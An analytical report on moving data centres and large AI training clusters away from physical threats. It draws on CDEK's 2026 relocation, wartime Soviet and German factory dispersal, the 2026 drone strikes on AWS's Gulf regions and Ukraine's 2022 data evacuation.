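CDEK, a Russian delivery company, moved about 95% of its services 3,000 kilometres from Novosibirsk to Moscow around the New Year of 2026. It completed the main stage in 24 hours on 1 January, and says it chose this approach so that customers would notice nothing. The CNews article mentions only data travelling by air, although its headline suggests that CDEK flew the data centre itself. According to the article, CDEK delivered 225 terabytes to storage systems in Moscow in a day and flew 300 terabytes in total on physical media. www1.ru (2026) repeats the 300-terabyte figure.

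CDEK also had two dedicated links between the cities, rated at 20 gigabits a second. If that is their combined speed, they would have needed about 25 hours at full capacity to carry the same 225 terabytes. The plane therefore roughly doubled the rate at which CDEK could move data. By 19 January the company had moved 1.17 petabytes (1,170 terabytes) and expected to move another 0.4. It said it had moved 90% of the total, but 1.17 out of 1.57 petabytes is about 75%.

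The amount of hardware was modest. By the same date CDEK had installed 83 servers, 86 storage systems and 69 network switches in Moscow, out of an eventual total of about 400 items. Yandex's three supercomputers had more than five times as many servers. Most of the difficulty was in the software, because about 400 interconnected systems had to keep working together while the company was split between Siberia and Moscow, with a delay on every message between the two.

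CDEK could do this because it had equipment running in Moscow before it switched off the equipment in Novosibirsk, so the main stage of its move was closer to failover than to relocation. An AI developer could also copy its data ahead, but it would need a second set of chips to keep a large training run going during the move, and if it had a second set, it would have much less need to move the first.

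Denis Khorikov, technical director of Smart Technologies, told CNews that preparing for a complex move can take up to six months. His company sells such moves and so has an interest in making them sound hard, but his examples are specific enough to be useful. On one job, the labels fell off the equipment in transit and engineers had to identify it by serial number. Servers that have run continuously for years sometimes fail to start, even after a proper shutdown and careful transport. He advises customers to rebuild the system as it was, get it working and modernise it later, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the move or the redesign caused a fault. Twitter could hardly follow that advice in Portland, where the rooms were different, and an AI developer that moves into whatever hall it can find will have the same problem.

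Khorikov has also handled an emergency in which a customer's data centre flooded. People carried the equipment out of the basement by hand and drove it to another site.

### Lifting 100,000 chips

Suppose a developer has to move 100,000 current Nvidia chips, held in 1,389 liquid-cooled racks of 72. If each rack weighs 1.4 tonnes, about a quarter more than one of Twitter's, the total is a little over 1,900 tonnes. A large lorry might take ten crated racks, so the developer would need 139 loads, or perhaps 200 with the switches, storage and coolant pumps. The weight is an assumption, but doubling it would add only about 60 loads. If speed mattered most, the developer could fly the racks out in about twenty trips by a cargo plane that carries 100 tonnes.

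Twitter's site was much heavier. The table compares the two using Isaacson's rack weight and X's figure of 48 megawatts for the capacity it gave up in Sacramento. It assumes that each AI rack draws between 100 kilowatts, which is Epoch AI's figure, and 130 kilowatts.

| | Twitter, Sacramento | 100,000-chip cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 5,200 | 1,389 |
| Total weight of racks | about 5,900 tonnes | about 1,900 tonnes |
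| Power per rack | about 9 kW | 100–130 kW |
| Power for all racks | 48 MW | 140–180 MW |

The AI cluster is easier to lift than Twitter's Sacramento servers because it weighs a third as much, but it is much harder to reconnect because it needs three to four times the power.

Packing would go more slowly than in Sacramento. After saving a checkpoint and shutting the cluster down, engineers have to isolate each rack from the cooling circuit, drain it, and cap the pipes so leftover coolant doesn't leak onto the electronics. Then they label and disconnect the cables and crate the rack. At Twitter's pace they would finish in six days. If fifty crews each prepared two racks a day, which seems more realistic for equipment the owner hopes to reuse, packing would take two weeks. Lorries can leave while packing continues, so transport within a country adds only a day or two after the last rack is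 ready.

Reconnecting everything is harder to estimate. Each chip needs at least one cable to the first layer of switches, which makes at least 100,000 cables, and there are more between the layers. At five minutes a cable, 200 technicians working ten-hour days would need about four days to connect the first layer alone. They would then have to refill and pressure-test the cooling system, start the racks and find any faults. Finishing all of this in two weeks would be very fast. With packing and the journey, the whole move would take about a month, if a suitable hall is ready at the destination.

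### Finding somewhere to plug them in

Cooling and electrical losses might add a fifth to the racks' consumption, so the new site needs roughly 170 to 220 megawatts. Sites with that much unused power are scarce, as a search for far less power shows. In July 2026 the Russian online retailer Ozon sought 200 rack positions at 10 kilowatts each in the Urals, Siberia or Kazakhstan, thousands of kilometres from Moscow. CNews described this as the first public request by a retailer for so much capacity outside the Moscow region. The request totalled 2 megawatts, enough for at most 20 of the AI racks, and Ozon was willing to split it between data centres. A developer trying to resume a large training run would find splitting much harder.

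Many companies may also be looking for space at once when there is a threat. When drones began to reach Moscow in 2023, firms tried to move their computing beyond the Urals and found that the commercial data centres there had almost no free capacity, according to Lrytas' *Dėl ukrainiečių atakų rusų duomenų centrų klientai bėga už Uralo* (2023). Space that does become available is soon taken. Tesla, another of Musk's companies, signed a lease on the Sacramento site within six months of Twitter's departure.

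Governments can slightly widen the search for spare capacity. The Russian decree that makes data centre operators reserve a tenth of their capacity also lets companies use data centres abroad if the FSB, the security service, approves, according to Baxtel's *Putin Allows Russian Firms to Use Foreign Data Centers After Drone Strikes* (2026). An operator would need about 2,000 megawatts of total capacity for its reserve to house this cluster, even if the government gave the whole reserve to an AI developer.

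A developer without a site ready to use has to prepare one, and the fastest known example is xAI's first Colossus cluster in Memphis. It is a good comparison because it was the same size, with 100,000 liquid-cooled Nvidia H100 chips, though these are an earlier generation. xAI reportedly built it in 122 days. It saved time by using an existing building, a former Electrolux site of 785,000 square feet, according to Teslarati, and by taking chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, according to Fortune (2024). A developer fleeing an attack would already have its chips and might find an empty factory, but it would still need transformers, pumps and chillers, and its neighbours would probably be ordering them at the same time.

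Four months is therefore optimistic for a site that starts as an empty shell. Building the Abilene site from the ground up took about two years, and a grid connection can take longer. Gas turbines on trailers could temporarily replace the grid if the site has a gas supply.

A company can also make room by removing existing servers, as Meta did when it emptied five neighbouring data centres of thousands of working racks to install 129,000 H100s, according to *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025). Yee Jiun Song, a Meta vice-president, said that taking working data centres out of service was extremely expensive, and that Meta had to do it quickly without causing outages that users would notice. This is probably the most promising option for a company with many data centres, because the power is already connected. But ordinary racks use so little power that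 the developer in this example would have to clear three or four neighbouring data centres the size of the Sacramento site, and then fit liquid cooling.

Somebody also has to visit the new site before the lorries leave. Khorikov has arrived at receiving sites to find that nobody had connected the power, or that there were no cables.

### Lost chip-hours

If 100,000 chips stand idle for 30 days, the owner loses 72 million chip-hours (100,000 × 24 × 30), where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. xAI trained its Grok-2 model on about 15,000 H100s, according to Fortune, and those chips would take 200 days to supply that many. The loss rises to 293 million chip-hours if the developer has to fit out an existing building at the speed of Colossus, and to about 1.75 billion if it has to build from scratch.

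These figures assume that everything works on the day the cluster restarts. If 5% of the chips need repairs and come back 60 days late, the company loses another 7.2 million chip-hours, a tenth of the loss from the 30-day move. The loss could be much larger if the parts are under export controls. A company in the middle of a training run may also have to keep the other 95% idle until the repairs are done, and it loses 2.4 million chip-hours for each day the whole cluster is idle.

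Bad cabling can reduce output even when every chip works. One slow connection can hold up thousands of others during training. Engineers may need weeks to find a connector that is dirty or only half seated, because it still carries data, but less reliably. If such faults slow the cluster by 5% in its first month, the owner loses 3.6 million more chip-hours.

Whether a move is worth these losses depends on how likely the owner thinks an attack is. Suppose the chips have three useful years left, an attack would destroy all of them, the owner can't replace them, and the new site is perfectly safe. Moving then saves chip-hours on average if the chance of an attack is greater than the share of those three years that the chips would spend idle because of the move.

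| Destination | Days idle | Chip-hours lost | Chance of total loss above which moving pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall ready and waiting | 30 | 72 million | about 3% |
| Existing building, fitted out at the speed of Colossus | 122 | 293 million | about 11% |
| New construction | 730 | 1.75 billion | about 67% |

Most of these assumptions favour moving. Drones rarely destroy a whole site. If a strike would wreck only a third of the chips, the thresholds triple to about 8% and 33%, and moving to a site that still has to be built is never worthwhile. Chips also lose value as newer ones appear, so hours lost now are worth more than hours saved in the third year. But a strike can leave surviving chips without power or cooling for months, and the owner may then have to move them anyway. An owner with a hall ready could reasonably move even if the risk of attack is fairly small, while one that has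 to build would usually do better to stay, copy its weights elsewhere and protect the site.

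## What moving factories did to output in the Second World War

The estimate that a developer might need a month to move a large AI cluster is only a calculation, because nobody is known to have moved one. Wartime factory moves provide better evidence. The Soviet Union moved more than 1,500 enterprises out of the German army's path in 1941 and 1942, and Germany dispersed its aircraft industry in 1944 to protect it from Allied bombers. Historians and American investigators later used both countries' records to estimate what happened to output.

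### The Soviet evacuation

Soviet planners assumed that the army would stop an invader at the frontier, so nobody had planned how to save the factories behind it, according to the economic historian Mark Harrison in *Industry and the Economy* (2009). On the second day of the invasion, Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank factory in Leningrad to look into moving to the Urals. On the third, he set up a committee to evacuate industry and ordered the country's main rolling mill for tank armour to be moved from Mariupol, on the southern coast. There may have been some earlier preparation, since an American military attaché reported machinery and workers leaving the Moscow area for the east as early as late 1940.

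The first wave of the evacuation lasted until the end of 1941, and a smaller one followed in 1942 as the Germans advanced on Stalingrad. *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943* counts 1,523 large defence enterprises among those that moved. Nearly half of the evacuated factories went to the Urals. Harrison gives a total of a million wagonloads and roughly estimates that the move involved up to an eighth of Soviet industry's assets. That averages more than 600 wagons per enterprise, though some wagons presumably carried loose stocks. By comparison, the 100,000-chip cluster in the previous section would fill about 140 lorries.

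Moves were hard to time because a factory that left early gave up production it could still have delivered, and one that left late lost everything. If a factory went far east, its wagons took too long to return for the next load, but if it stopped short, the front might soon reach it. The same railways were carrying supplies to the army in the other direction, and there were too few people to dismantle and load the machines.

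The regions that received the factories mostly lacked the power, transport, workers and housing to run them. In the city of Kirov, evacuees made up 30% of the population by January 1942. How quickly factories resumed production varied widely. The Kharkov tractor factory left in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks, while some others that left that year were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers.

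It is hard to say which outcome was more typical. Klimanov and Potemkina (2020) reviewed the Russian research on the evacuation and found good regional studies but no comprehensive one, so any national figure for plants that arrived with machines missing, or without power, needs caution. The CIA (1949) described the move as a wholesale transfer of complete plants and reported that nearly all of them were still at their new sites. *Soviet Industry*, a newspaper article from October 1941, described a large plant that left Kiev within three days of receiving the order and soon resumed production. But its correspondent was writing from the wartime Soviet Union and probably saw the factories officials wanted him to see.

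Preparation at the destination could save months. Harrison recounts how Stalin sent Vasilii Emelianov, a defence manager, to Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, to restart tank production with evacuated equipment. The factory could not make some turret parts without a heavy press, which in peacetime would have taken four to six months to install. Workers had already laid the concrete foundations, and the managers brought in camp beds and food so that work could continue without the usual breaks. The press was running within a fortnight. This is Emelianov's account of his own success, but a crew with the foundations ready could plausibly beat a peacetime schedule by that much.

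### How much of the Soviet fall came from the move

Soviet GDP was 34% lower in 1942 than in 1940, and most civilian branches of the economy had lost between half and two thirds of their output, according to Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*. The evacuation does not account for all of this. Industrial output stayed below its pre-war level until 1944 mainly because Germany had occupied a large part of the country, according to Harrison's *Total output and the productivity of labour in Soviet industry, 1940-1945*.

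If the evacuated factories held an eighth of industrial assets and all stood idle throughout 1942, industry would have lost about 12% of its pre-war output that year, which is a rough ceiling on the direct effect. With an average delay of six months, the loss would have been about 6%. These figures assume that the evacuated machines were about as productive as the rest, but defence plants may well have been more productive.

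The ceiling also leaves out the harm to everyone else. The government rebuilt the defence industry in the interior by taking labour, food, power, machinery and building materials from the civilian economy. Steel and fuel output fell as much as the output of consumer goods, and by 1942 the shortages threatened to stop the arms factories too. An AI developer that moves to a new region and needs 200 megawatts would also compete with the local grid's existing users.

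Soviet defence output more than trebled between 1940 and 1942, despite the evacuation. Harrison attributes much of the gain to more efficient use of the labour, materials and factories that the industry already had. Soviet factories had switched to mass production before the war and were becoming very good at it. Output would presumably have risen even faster if the Germans had not advanced beyond the frontier and the factories had stayed where they were.

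The Soviet factories could not have kept producing where they were, because the Germans would have captured them or Stalin's demolition crews would have wrecked them first. Moving a factory was therefore worthwhile even if it then stood idle for a year in the Urals. The owner of a data centre in the path of an invading army faces a similar choice, though this is usually not true if the only threat is drones.

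### From 27 aircraft plants to 300 sites

Germany had more warning. From the start, the Air Ministry had kept most buildings at new aircraft plants below about 75,000 square feet and spaced them out, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947). After British raids on Bremen in 1940 and 1941, the manufacturer Focke-Wulf decided to move production to four towns in the east, beyond the bombers' range. The distance protected the company for about two years, until American bombers wrecked the plant in one of the towns, Marienburg, in October 1943. Later raids hit the other three.

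The ministry finished a plan to disperse the whole industry in 1942, but the high command disliked that it was defensive and industrialists thought it would be costly and inefficient. The general order to disperse came only in February 1944, when large American formations attacked plants deep inside Germany for several days. Saur, the official in charge, planned to split 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones, and production had moved into about 300 of these by the end of the war. The engine makers spread from about 51 plants to 249 locations between April and August 1944.

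Companies had to find their own premises, which included textile mills and car barns. They usually ran extra shifts before a move to build up a stock of parts, so final assembly could continue while the machines were in transit. A few had spare machines to set up at the new site first. The authorities often ordered the workers to follow, which kept experienced people with the equipment. Even so, dispersal usually reduced output temporarily. Junkers said moving its engine production into tunnels at Nordhausen had set it back three months.

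BMW fared worse. It began moving engine production from Munich to a railway tunnel in Alsace in June 1944 and finished in September, just as the Allied armies approached. It then had to move everything back to scattered sites around Munich, which took until November. It lost more engines to the two moves than to the earlier bombing.

The Survey estimated that bombing reduced German production by about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when Germany reported building 53,000. It attributed about half of the loss to the destruction of plants and half to dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. On those figures, dispersal reduced production by about 9,000 aircraft, or 13% of what Germany would have built without the bombing.

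That number is uncertain. The investigators calculated the total loss by subtracting actual production from the official plans, which assumes that the industry could have met them. They based this assumption on the opinion of Frydag, who had run the committee responsible for aircraft production and had every reason to blame the bombs for any shortfall. The Survey itself complained that the senior officials it interrogated were all trying to justify themselves. It also judged that Germany would probably have lost as many aircraft, or more, if it had not dispersed. The policy may well have been worthwhile, because the 9,000 figure counts the aircraft lost through dispersal but not those that dispersal may have saved.

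German aircraft production rose while the factories were dispersing. They delivered 25,527 aircraft in 1943 and 39,807 in 1944, and monthly output more than doubled between February and July 1944. This was possible because most factories had been working a single shift and had at least twice the capacity they needed. They had also ordered materials for a large expansion months earlier. Saur lengthened the working week to 72 hours, the workforce included prisoners and other forced labourers, and his staff threatened to send managers to the Dachau concentration camp. An AI developer that already runs its chips day and night cannot raise output by running them for more hours.

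Frydag estimated that dispersal also required 20% more workers, many of them to move materials, inspect parts and chase late deliveries. The share of the workforce not directly building aircraft rose from just over 40% to just over 50%. Good managers were even scarcer, because a company that had needed one management team for a single plant now needed one for every site.

### Railways, water and power

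Germany's dispersed aircraft industry was very hard to bomb. Allied intelligence lost track of many sites and estimated that Germany would build 22,440 aircraft in 1944, little more than half the real number. But factories now had to move wings, tails and engines long distances for assembly. They also had to move, over similar distances, the master tools they used to check that parts from different sites would fit together.

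The railways linking the dispersed factories were easier to find than the factories themselves. German aircraft production and output per worker both fell after July 1944, which the Survey attributed mostly to an overloaded transport system that could no longer keep parts moving between the sites. By the end of the year, many assembly plants were intact but could not get engines or components. Dispersal contributed to the collapse, but so did fuel shortages and the loss of territory. A concentrated industry would also have needed railways, but far fewer journeys for each aircraft.

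Local services were another weak point, as Daimler-Benz found when it moved engine production into a gypsum mine near Heidelberg. The mine depended on the town's electricity supply, which failed whenever bombs damaged the local power stations. The company had planned its own generators and waterworks but never finished them. Damp damaged the machine tools, and the goods lift was not ready until the beginning of 1945. In March 1945 bombers attacked a nearby railway bridge and damaged the power cables, the main waterworks, the access road and the railway line, though only a few rocks fell inside the mine. The managers concluded that an underground plant was hopeless without its own power and water, and a data centre in a bunker could face the same problem.

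Wooden factories hidden in forests worked better. Messerschmitt compared one at Gauting, in Bavaria, with an underground plant at Kematen, in Austria:

| | Forest factory, Gauting | Underground plant, Kematen |
|---|---|---|
| Production space planned | 60,000 sq ft | 45,000 sq ft |
| Production space completed | 60,000 sq ft | 27,000 sq ft |
| Building time | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
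| Cost | 700,000 marks | 4.1 million marks |
| Working time lost to air raids | 50 hours a month | none |

The underground plant cost about thirteen times as much per square foot of production space. The Allies never found the exact location of any forest factory. Trees could not hide a large AI cluster, because they would not conceal its heat or power lines, but they might hide a few racks.

By the end of the war, Germany was trying to bring production back together and had half built two concrete bunkers, each with about a million square feet of floor space.

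Dispersal overwhelmed the government's inspectors too. The Air Ministry had an inspection office with staff in each main plant, and in the winter of 1943–44 it suddenly needed inspectors in several times as many places. It could not find enough, so it authorised the companies' own inspectors to approve the work. Saur ordered an end to this, but the practice continued unofficially because the office was so short of staff. The Survey found no evidence that manufacturers took advantage, although parts from different sites did not always fit. The manufacturers and the government both wanted working aircraft, but a regulator that let an AI company inspect itself after a move could not count on their interests matching so closely.

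### How far a cluster resembles a factory

Aircraft parts can sit in a shed for a week before they are used, but chips training a model together need one another's results immediately. If a developer spread 100,000 chips over 300 sites, each site would have four or five racks drawing about half a megawatt in total. Finding the power would be much easier than for a single large hall, but the developer could hardly train a frontier model that way and would have to guard 300 sites. The data lines between them would also be as tempting a target as the German railways were.

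Machine tools are also much tougher than computers. Bombing had destroyed only about 5% of the machine tools in the German engine industry by September 1944, and crews often dug heavy equipment out of the rubble and soon had it working again. The motors and electrical controls suffered most, especially from fire. An AI rack is almost entirely electronics, so a developer can't expect to recover its machines from a burned building as often as the Germans did, which strengthens the case for moving chips before a strike.

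The German companies built up spare parts before a move and used them while the machines were in transit, but computing cannot be stored in the same way. A developer can finish a training run early and keep the model, but it cannot answer next month's questions from users in advance.

An AI developer can send its work to other machines. The German aircraft industry did something similar, because several companies built the same aircraft under licence. When bombs hit Focke-Wulf's only source of tail assemblies in May 1944, the committee that coordinated production supplied Focke-Wulf from the reserves of two other manufacturers, Arado and Fieseler, while the damaged plant moved to new sites. This was possible only because Arado and Fieseler already had the tools and had already made the parts. An AI developer also needs chips elsewhere, but it can copy the model to them without stopping the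 original machines, whereas a factory has to stop its machine tools to move them.

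## Amazon's Gulf cloud regions, 2026: moving the work after the strike

Amazon's cloud customers in the Gulf could move their work elsewhere without moving the machines, unlike the German aircraft makers. Most of them seem to have started only after the first drones had hit. AWS has one region in the United Arab Emirates and another in Bahrain, each with three availability zones. The case is unusually easy to follow because AWS issued notices every few hours in the first days, and customers and monitoring sites kept copies.

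### Fire, power and water

At about 4:30 pm Emirati time on 1 March, objects struck a data centre in AWS's mec1-az2 zone, "creating sparks and fire", according to an AWS notice that a user reposted on Hacker News. The fire service needed the building to have no live electricity while it fought the fire, so it cut the backup generators as well as the mains supply. AWS then had to wait for permission to switch the power back on.

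By the next morning, a second Emirati zone, mec1-az3, had failed and a zone in Bahrain had lost power. Almost 36 hours after the first strike, AWS confirmed that drones were responsible. Two of its sites in the Emirates had taken direct hits, and a drone had landed close to one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and the power supply, and in some places the water used to put out fires caused more damage.

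The explosions may have destroyed little. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* cites an internal AWS document, obtained by Business Insider, on the Dubai site that took a direct hit. It lists 14 server racks as out of service and five more as affected. Water had entered the building and the cooling had failed. A second Dubai site had an indirect hit and a small fire, which doesn't quite match AWS's public count of two direct hits. The rack figures may come from an early inspection that didn't cover the whole building. But if they are roughly right, the fire, the water and the loss of power and cooling did far more harm to the service than the blast.

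### Why losing two zones is much worse than losing one

AWS designs a region to keep working when one zone fails. Services that span the region, such as its S3 file storage, keep their data in several zones, so AWS can send requests to the zones that still work. A rented server and its disk normally exist in only one zone. If that zone fails, the customer has to start a replacement in another zone, using a snapshot (a saved copy of the disk) if there is one. The surviving zones also need enough free machines for the customers who move there.

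In Bahrain, moving work out of the failed zone mostly succeeded at first. AWS reported the first errors at 05:56 UTC on 2 March, according to copies of its notices in Pingoru's *Multiple services — me-south-1* (2026). About three hours later it had shifted most services' traffic to other zones. After eight and a half hours it had restored customers' ability to start servers and manage networks in the other two zones, where existing servers had kept running.

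The Emirates had lost two zones out of three, which is much harder to survive than losing one. Suppose the zones are the same size and equally busy. If one fails, each of the others takes on half of its work, so the region can cope if each zone was at most two thirds full. If two fail, the last zone has to do the work of all three, which is possible only if each was at most a third full. Few companies would pay to keep two thirds of their machines idle. Capacity can also run short within a single zone. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, said in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) that a zone's other data centres can take over if one is lost, but that after several losses there may not be enough capacity left.

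Storage can also fail before the last copy is gone. Many databases that keep three copies accept a change only once two of them have recorded it, because otherwise the copies could differ. With two zones down, such a database stops even though one good copy survives. AWS did not say whether this happened to DynamoDB, one of its main databases, but its engineers had to repair parts of it by hand. They also changed the S3 software to run on the remaining equipment.

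By 3 March customers in the Emirates could save new files to S3 and read them back, according to the notices in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* (2026). Attempts to read files saved before the strikes still often failed, and AWS said full recovery depended on restoring the damaged infrastructure. Many other AWS services rely on S3 and DynamoDB, so customers also had trouble in the third zone, which was otherwise operating normally.

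### From "use another zone" to "leave the region"

AWS's advice to customers in Bahrain changed completely in a day and a half.

| Time since the first notice | AWS's advice for Bahrain |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Use the region's other zones |
| 5 hours | For immediate recovery, restore from snapshots in another zone or another region |
| 8 hours | Consider exporting databases from the damaged zone as a precaution |
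| 17 hours | Back up data outside the region, if able to |
| 18 hours | Back up now, and potentially move to another region |
| 35 hours | Move to another region now |

The 18-hour notice was also the first to mention drones. Until then AWS had told customers in Bahrain about a "localized power issue". A customer who believed that might reasonably have waited, or moved to the next zone, within reach of the same drones. AWS may not have been certain of the cause, or the authorities may have asked it not to say. Customers in the Emirates got the stronger advice earlier. By the morning of 2 March, AWS was telling them to get important data out, according to The Stack's *get your data out now says aws on me central 1*. That evening, Gulf time, the software company Red Hat told its own customers there to recover from remote backups, ideally in Europe (Red Hat, *AWS Outage*, 2026).

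Estimates of the repair time were even less useful. On 1 March, AWS expected repairs in the Emirates to take several hours, and on 2 March at least a day. On 30 April it said several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). It still listed 37 services there as disrupted and had suspended billing. By September it had given up on mec1-az2. The early estimates were probably honest, since nobody could survey the building while it was flooded and still on fire. The war also hampered later repairs. Centrum.cz notes that the Strait of Hormuz was still closed at the end of April, which made it slower and more expensive to bring in heavy electrical and cooling equipment.

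Outsiders soon had much less information. On 3 March AWS stopped publishing updates on Bahrain and began sending them only to affected customers. Pingoru, which collects status notices automatically, lists the incident as resolved on 21 April, but about two weeks later the database company MongoDB was telling its customers that nothing they had in Bahrain was running.

### What moved, and what got in the way

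Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company based in Dubai, made the fastest move on record. It moved between regions overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully restored, according to Centrum.cz. The news site EnterpriseAM also resumed service from another AWS region, after its staff filled in missing data by hand from their office systems. Kong, whose software manages traffic between other companies' programs, restored a partial, read-only service on 2 March, just over a day after the first strike. Customers' systems could connect, but nobody could change a setting (Kong, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region*, 2026).

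Securiti, a privacy software company, recovered much more slowly. On 2 March it told customers that it would restore its Emirati services when AWS recovered. By 6 March it had regained its connection to one database. On 17 March it was still waiting for AWS to fully restore the second zone, and was offering to help any customer who wanted to leave the country permanently.

Companies are more likely to publicise a fast recovery than a slow one, so Careem's overnight recovery is probably not typical. AWS says most customers in both countries restarted elsewhere, but it has not said how many did or how long they took.

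The move was hardest for customers who had not copied their data beforehand. They needed AWS's backup and migration tools, which the strikes had impaired. AWS acknowledged this and prioritised repairing them. It also limited how many new servers anyone could start in the Emirates, because its own basic services needed the same scarce machines to recover. It pointed customers to the United States, Europe and Asia Pacific, which presumably helped to keep demand from overwhelming any one region.

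AWS also suspended the automatic deletion of old backups where it could. This was sensible, since an old snapshot might now be the only copy of a customer's data. But some data was then kept past the deletion date the customer had set, and a customer with a legal duty to delete it would have had to notice this and deal with it later.

Besides re-establishing their data, customers had to point their applications and users' traffic at the new location. Those who only changed zones could reassign their existing internet addresses. Encryption could add work because AWS's keys ordinarily work only in the region where the customer created them, and an encrypted backup needs a usable key at its destination. A customer that kept its access logs only in the damaged region might also have lost the record of who had opened its files, just as its staff were copying everything in a hurry.

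### What AWS could not recover

Reports of the permanent losses seem to disagree because AWS posted two updates on 15 September 2026, one about the Emirates and one about Bahrain. In the Emirates update, which StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage* reproduces, AWS says it cannot restore data held only in the zone mec1-az2. In the other, it says it cannot restore data held only in the Bahrain region. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* and Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, cover both. The loss therefore covers one of three zones in the Emirates and all of Bahrain, not two buildings.

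AWS was still trying to recover the other two Emirati zones. In March it had described one of them, mec1-az1, as operating normally, and it did not explain what had changed. It promised an update in the coming months on restoring services in the Emirates, and one in early 2027 on Bahrain.

Bahrain's customers lost more even though they had more warning. The second zone failed within a day of the first in the Emirates, but about a month after the first in Bahrain. AWS services in Bahrain were disrupted again later in March, and in April the loss of a second zone took the whole region offline. Reuters reported that most customers had left by then. The rest may have stayed because of data rules or the cost of moving, or because their own servers were in a healthy zone and seemed fine. By early May, the remaining customers could not run, change or move anything in Bahrain, or restore from backups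 there, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026).

The month between the failures was probably the best chance customers in Bahrain had to move their data. A region that has lost one zone can look healthy because it is designed to keep running, but it has no protection against the next loss. Customers who could copy their data out cheaply should have done so after the first failure.

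AWS gave no figure for the amount of data lost, whereas Yandex later published a percentage for its own cloud. AWS said only that it could not restore *access*, so some disks may still hold data that a specialist laboratory could read. AWS is replacing the damaged equipment in the Emirates, and somebody has to guard the old disks until they are destroyed, even though the owners have already written off the contents.

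### Banks whose data had to stay in the country

Customers of several large Emirati banks, including Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, had trouble with mobile apps and phone banking after the strikes. It was unclear at first whether AWS was the cause, as The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) noted. Reuters later cited a person familiar with the situation who said the AWS outages had affected some banking operations. The banks restored services quickly, according to Khaleej Times' *Cybersecurity* (2026), and analysts said financial institutions had rerouted transactions and prioritised settlement traffic.

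AWS was telling all its customers to move their workloads out of the Middle East, but Gulf countries usually require banks to keep customer data at home. The Emirati central bank issued short-term no-objection certificates that let banks move some data to foreign data centres. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026), citing a report in The Banker, was published on 10 March, so banks had the certificates within nine days of the first strike. No other Gulf state had loosened its rules in the same way by then.

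Nine days is quick for a regulator, and a temporary certificate for some of the data lets it keep more control than dropping the rule would. But data can be copied only while it is readable, so a certificate that arrived after the fire could not have saved a bank's records if they were held solely in mec1-az2. If the central bank had approved certificates in advance, to take effect when a zone failed or a war began, banks could have prepared the foreign copy and acted on the first day. Even that would not help when a zone fails without warning. To protect against that, a bank needs to keep a second copy elsewhere at all times, and that copy has to be abroad if the whole country is within range.

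The American rule on where data must be stored kept sensitive government data away from the drones, while the Emirati rule kept data within their range. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said that sensitive government workloads stay in facilities in the United States, though some contractor and non-operational data may have been affected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

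In September the Emirati central bank issued new operational risk rules, including a four-hour deadline for reporting major disruptions (Rasheed, 2026, *UAE Central Bank Redraws Operational Risk Management Rules for Financial Sector*). Four hours after the first errors in Bahrain, AWS was still describing a local power problem. Under the new rules, a bank in the same position could report on time that its app was down, but it might not be able to report the cause accurately.

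### Restarting a model and resuming a training run

Careem, Kong and the banks run ordinary software on ordinary servers, which a cloud provider has in every region. A customer can take a few dozen in one place and a few dozen in another. A company that answers users' questions with a finished AI model could move in much the same way. If it already had a copy of the weights in Europe, it could start as many copies of the model there as it could find chips for, send users to them, and add more as chips became free. It would probably recover more slowly than Careem, because spare AI chips are scarcer than spare servers, but it could offer a reduced service from the first day.

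A large training run is much harder to move, because it needs all its chips in one cluster. The Gulf case offers no evidence that anyone could have found room overnight for the work of the 100,000-chip cluster considered earlier. The run would have to wait until another large enough cluster became free.

To resume training, the developer would need its last checkpoint. After the strike, S3 customers in the Emirates struggled to read files they had saved before it. A developer that kept its checkpoints only in that region could have lost access to months of training, even while storage worked for new files. Copying one checkpoint a day to a distant region would limit the loss to a day's work.

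The damage in Dubai also suggests that a strike could stop far more chips than it damages. Nineteen damaged racks would be little more than 1% of that cluster's 1,389. But if firefighters cut the power and the cooling failed, the rest would stop too, and the owner could not restart them until the building was dry and repaired. The owner would have to either wait for that or start moving the racks out by lorry.

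## Ukraine's data and Estonia's data embassy: moving before the strike

Many of Amazon's Gulf customers began copying their data abroad only after drones had hit the data centres that held it. Ukraine's government started copying its data abroad within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, more than four years before Russia began to attack Kyiv's commercial data centres systematically. Estonia signed a treaty in 2017 for a protected room in Luxembourg, as a precaution against an attack that has not happened.

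### Three boxes from Dublin

On 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, Liam Maxwell of AWS had lunch with Ukraine's ambassador in London. They listed on paper the data that the state most needed to keep, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022). The list included the population register, land and property ownership, tax payments, education records and anti-corruption databases.

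AWS then sent three Snowballs, rugged portable storage devices, from Dublin to Poland, and Ukrainian officials helped get them overland to Kyiv, The Stack reported. The lunch was on a Thursday, and Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine’s data to preserve its present and build its future* reports that the devices reached their destinations in Ukraine late that Saturday night or early on Sunday. The hurry was justified, because a missile destroyed the government's backup data centre in Kyiv that same month, according to RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»* (2026).

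Officials loaded the devices from government servers. The Stack describes a Snowball as "petabyte-scale". If each device held about one petabyte, the first three carried less than a third of the more than 10 petabytes that Ukrainian institutions eventually moved to AWS. The rest must have gone over the network or on later trips.

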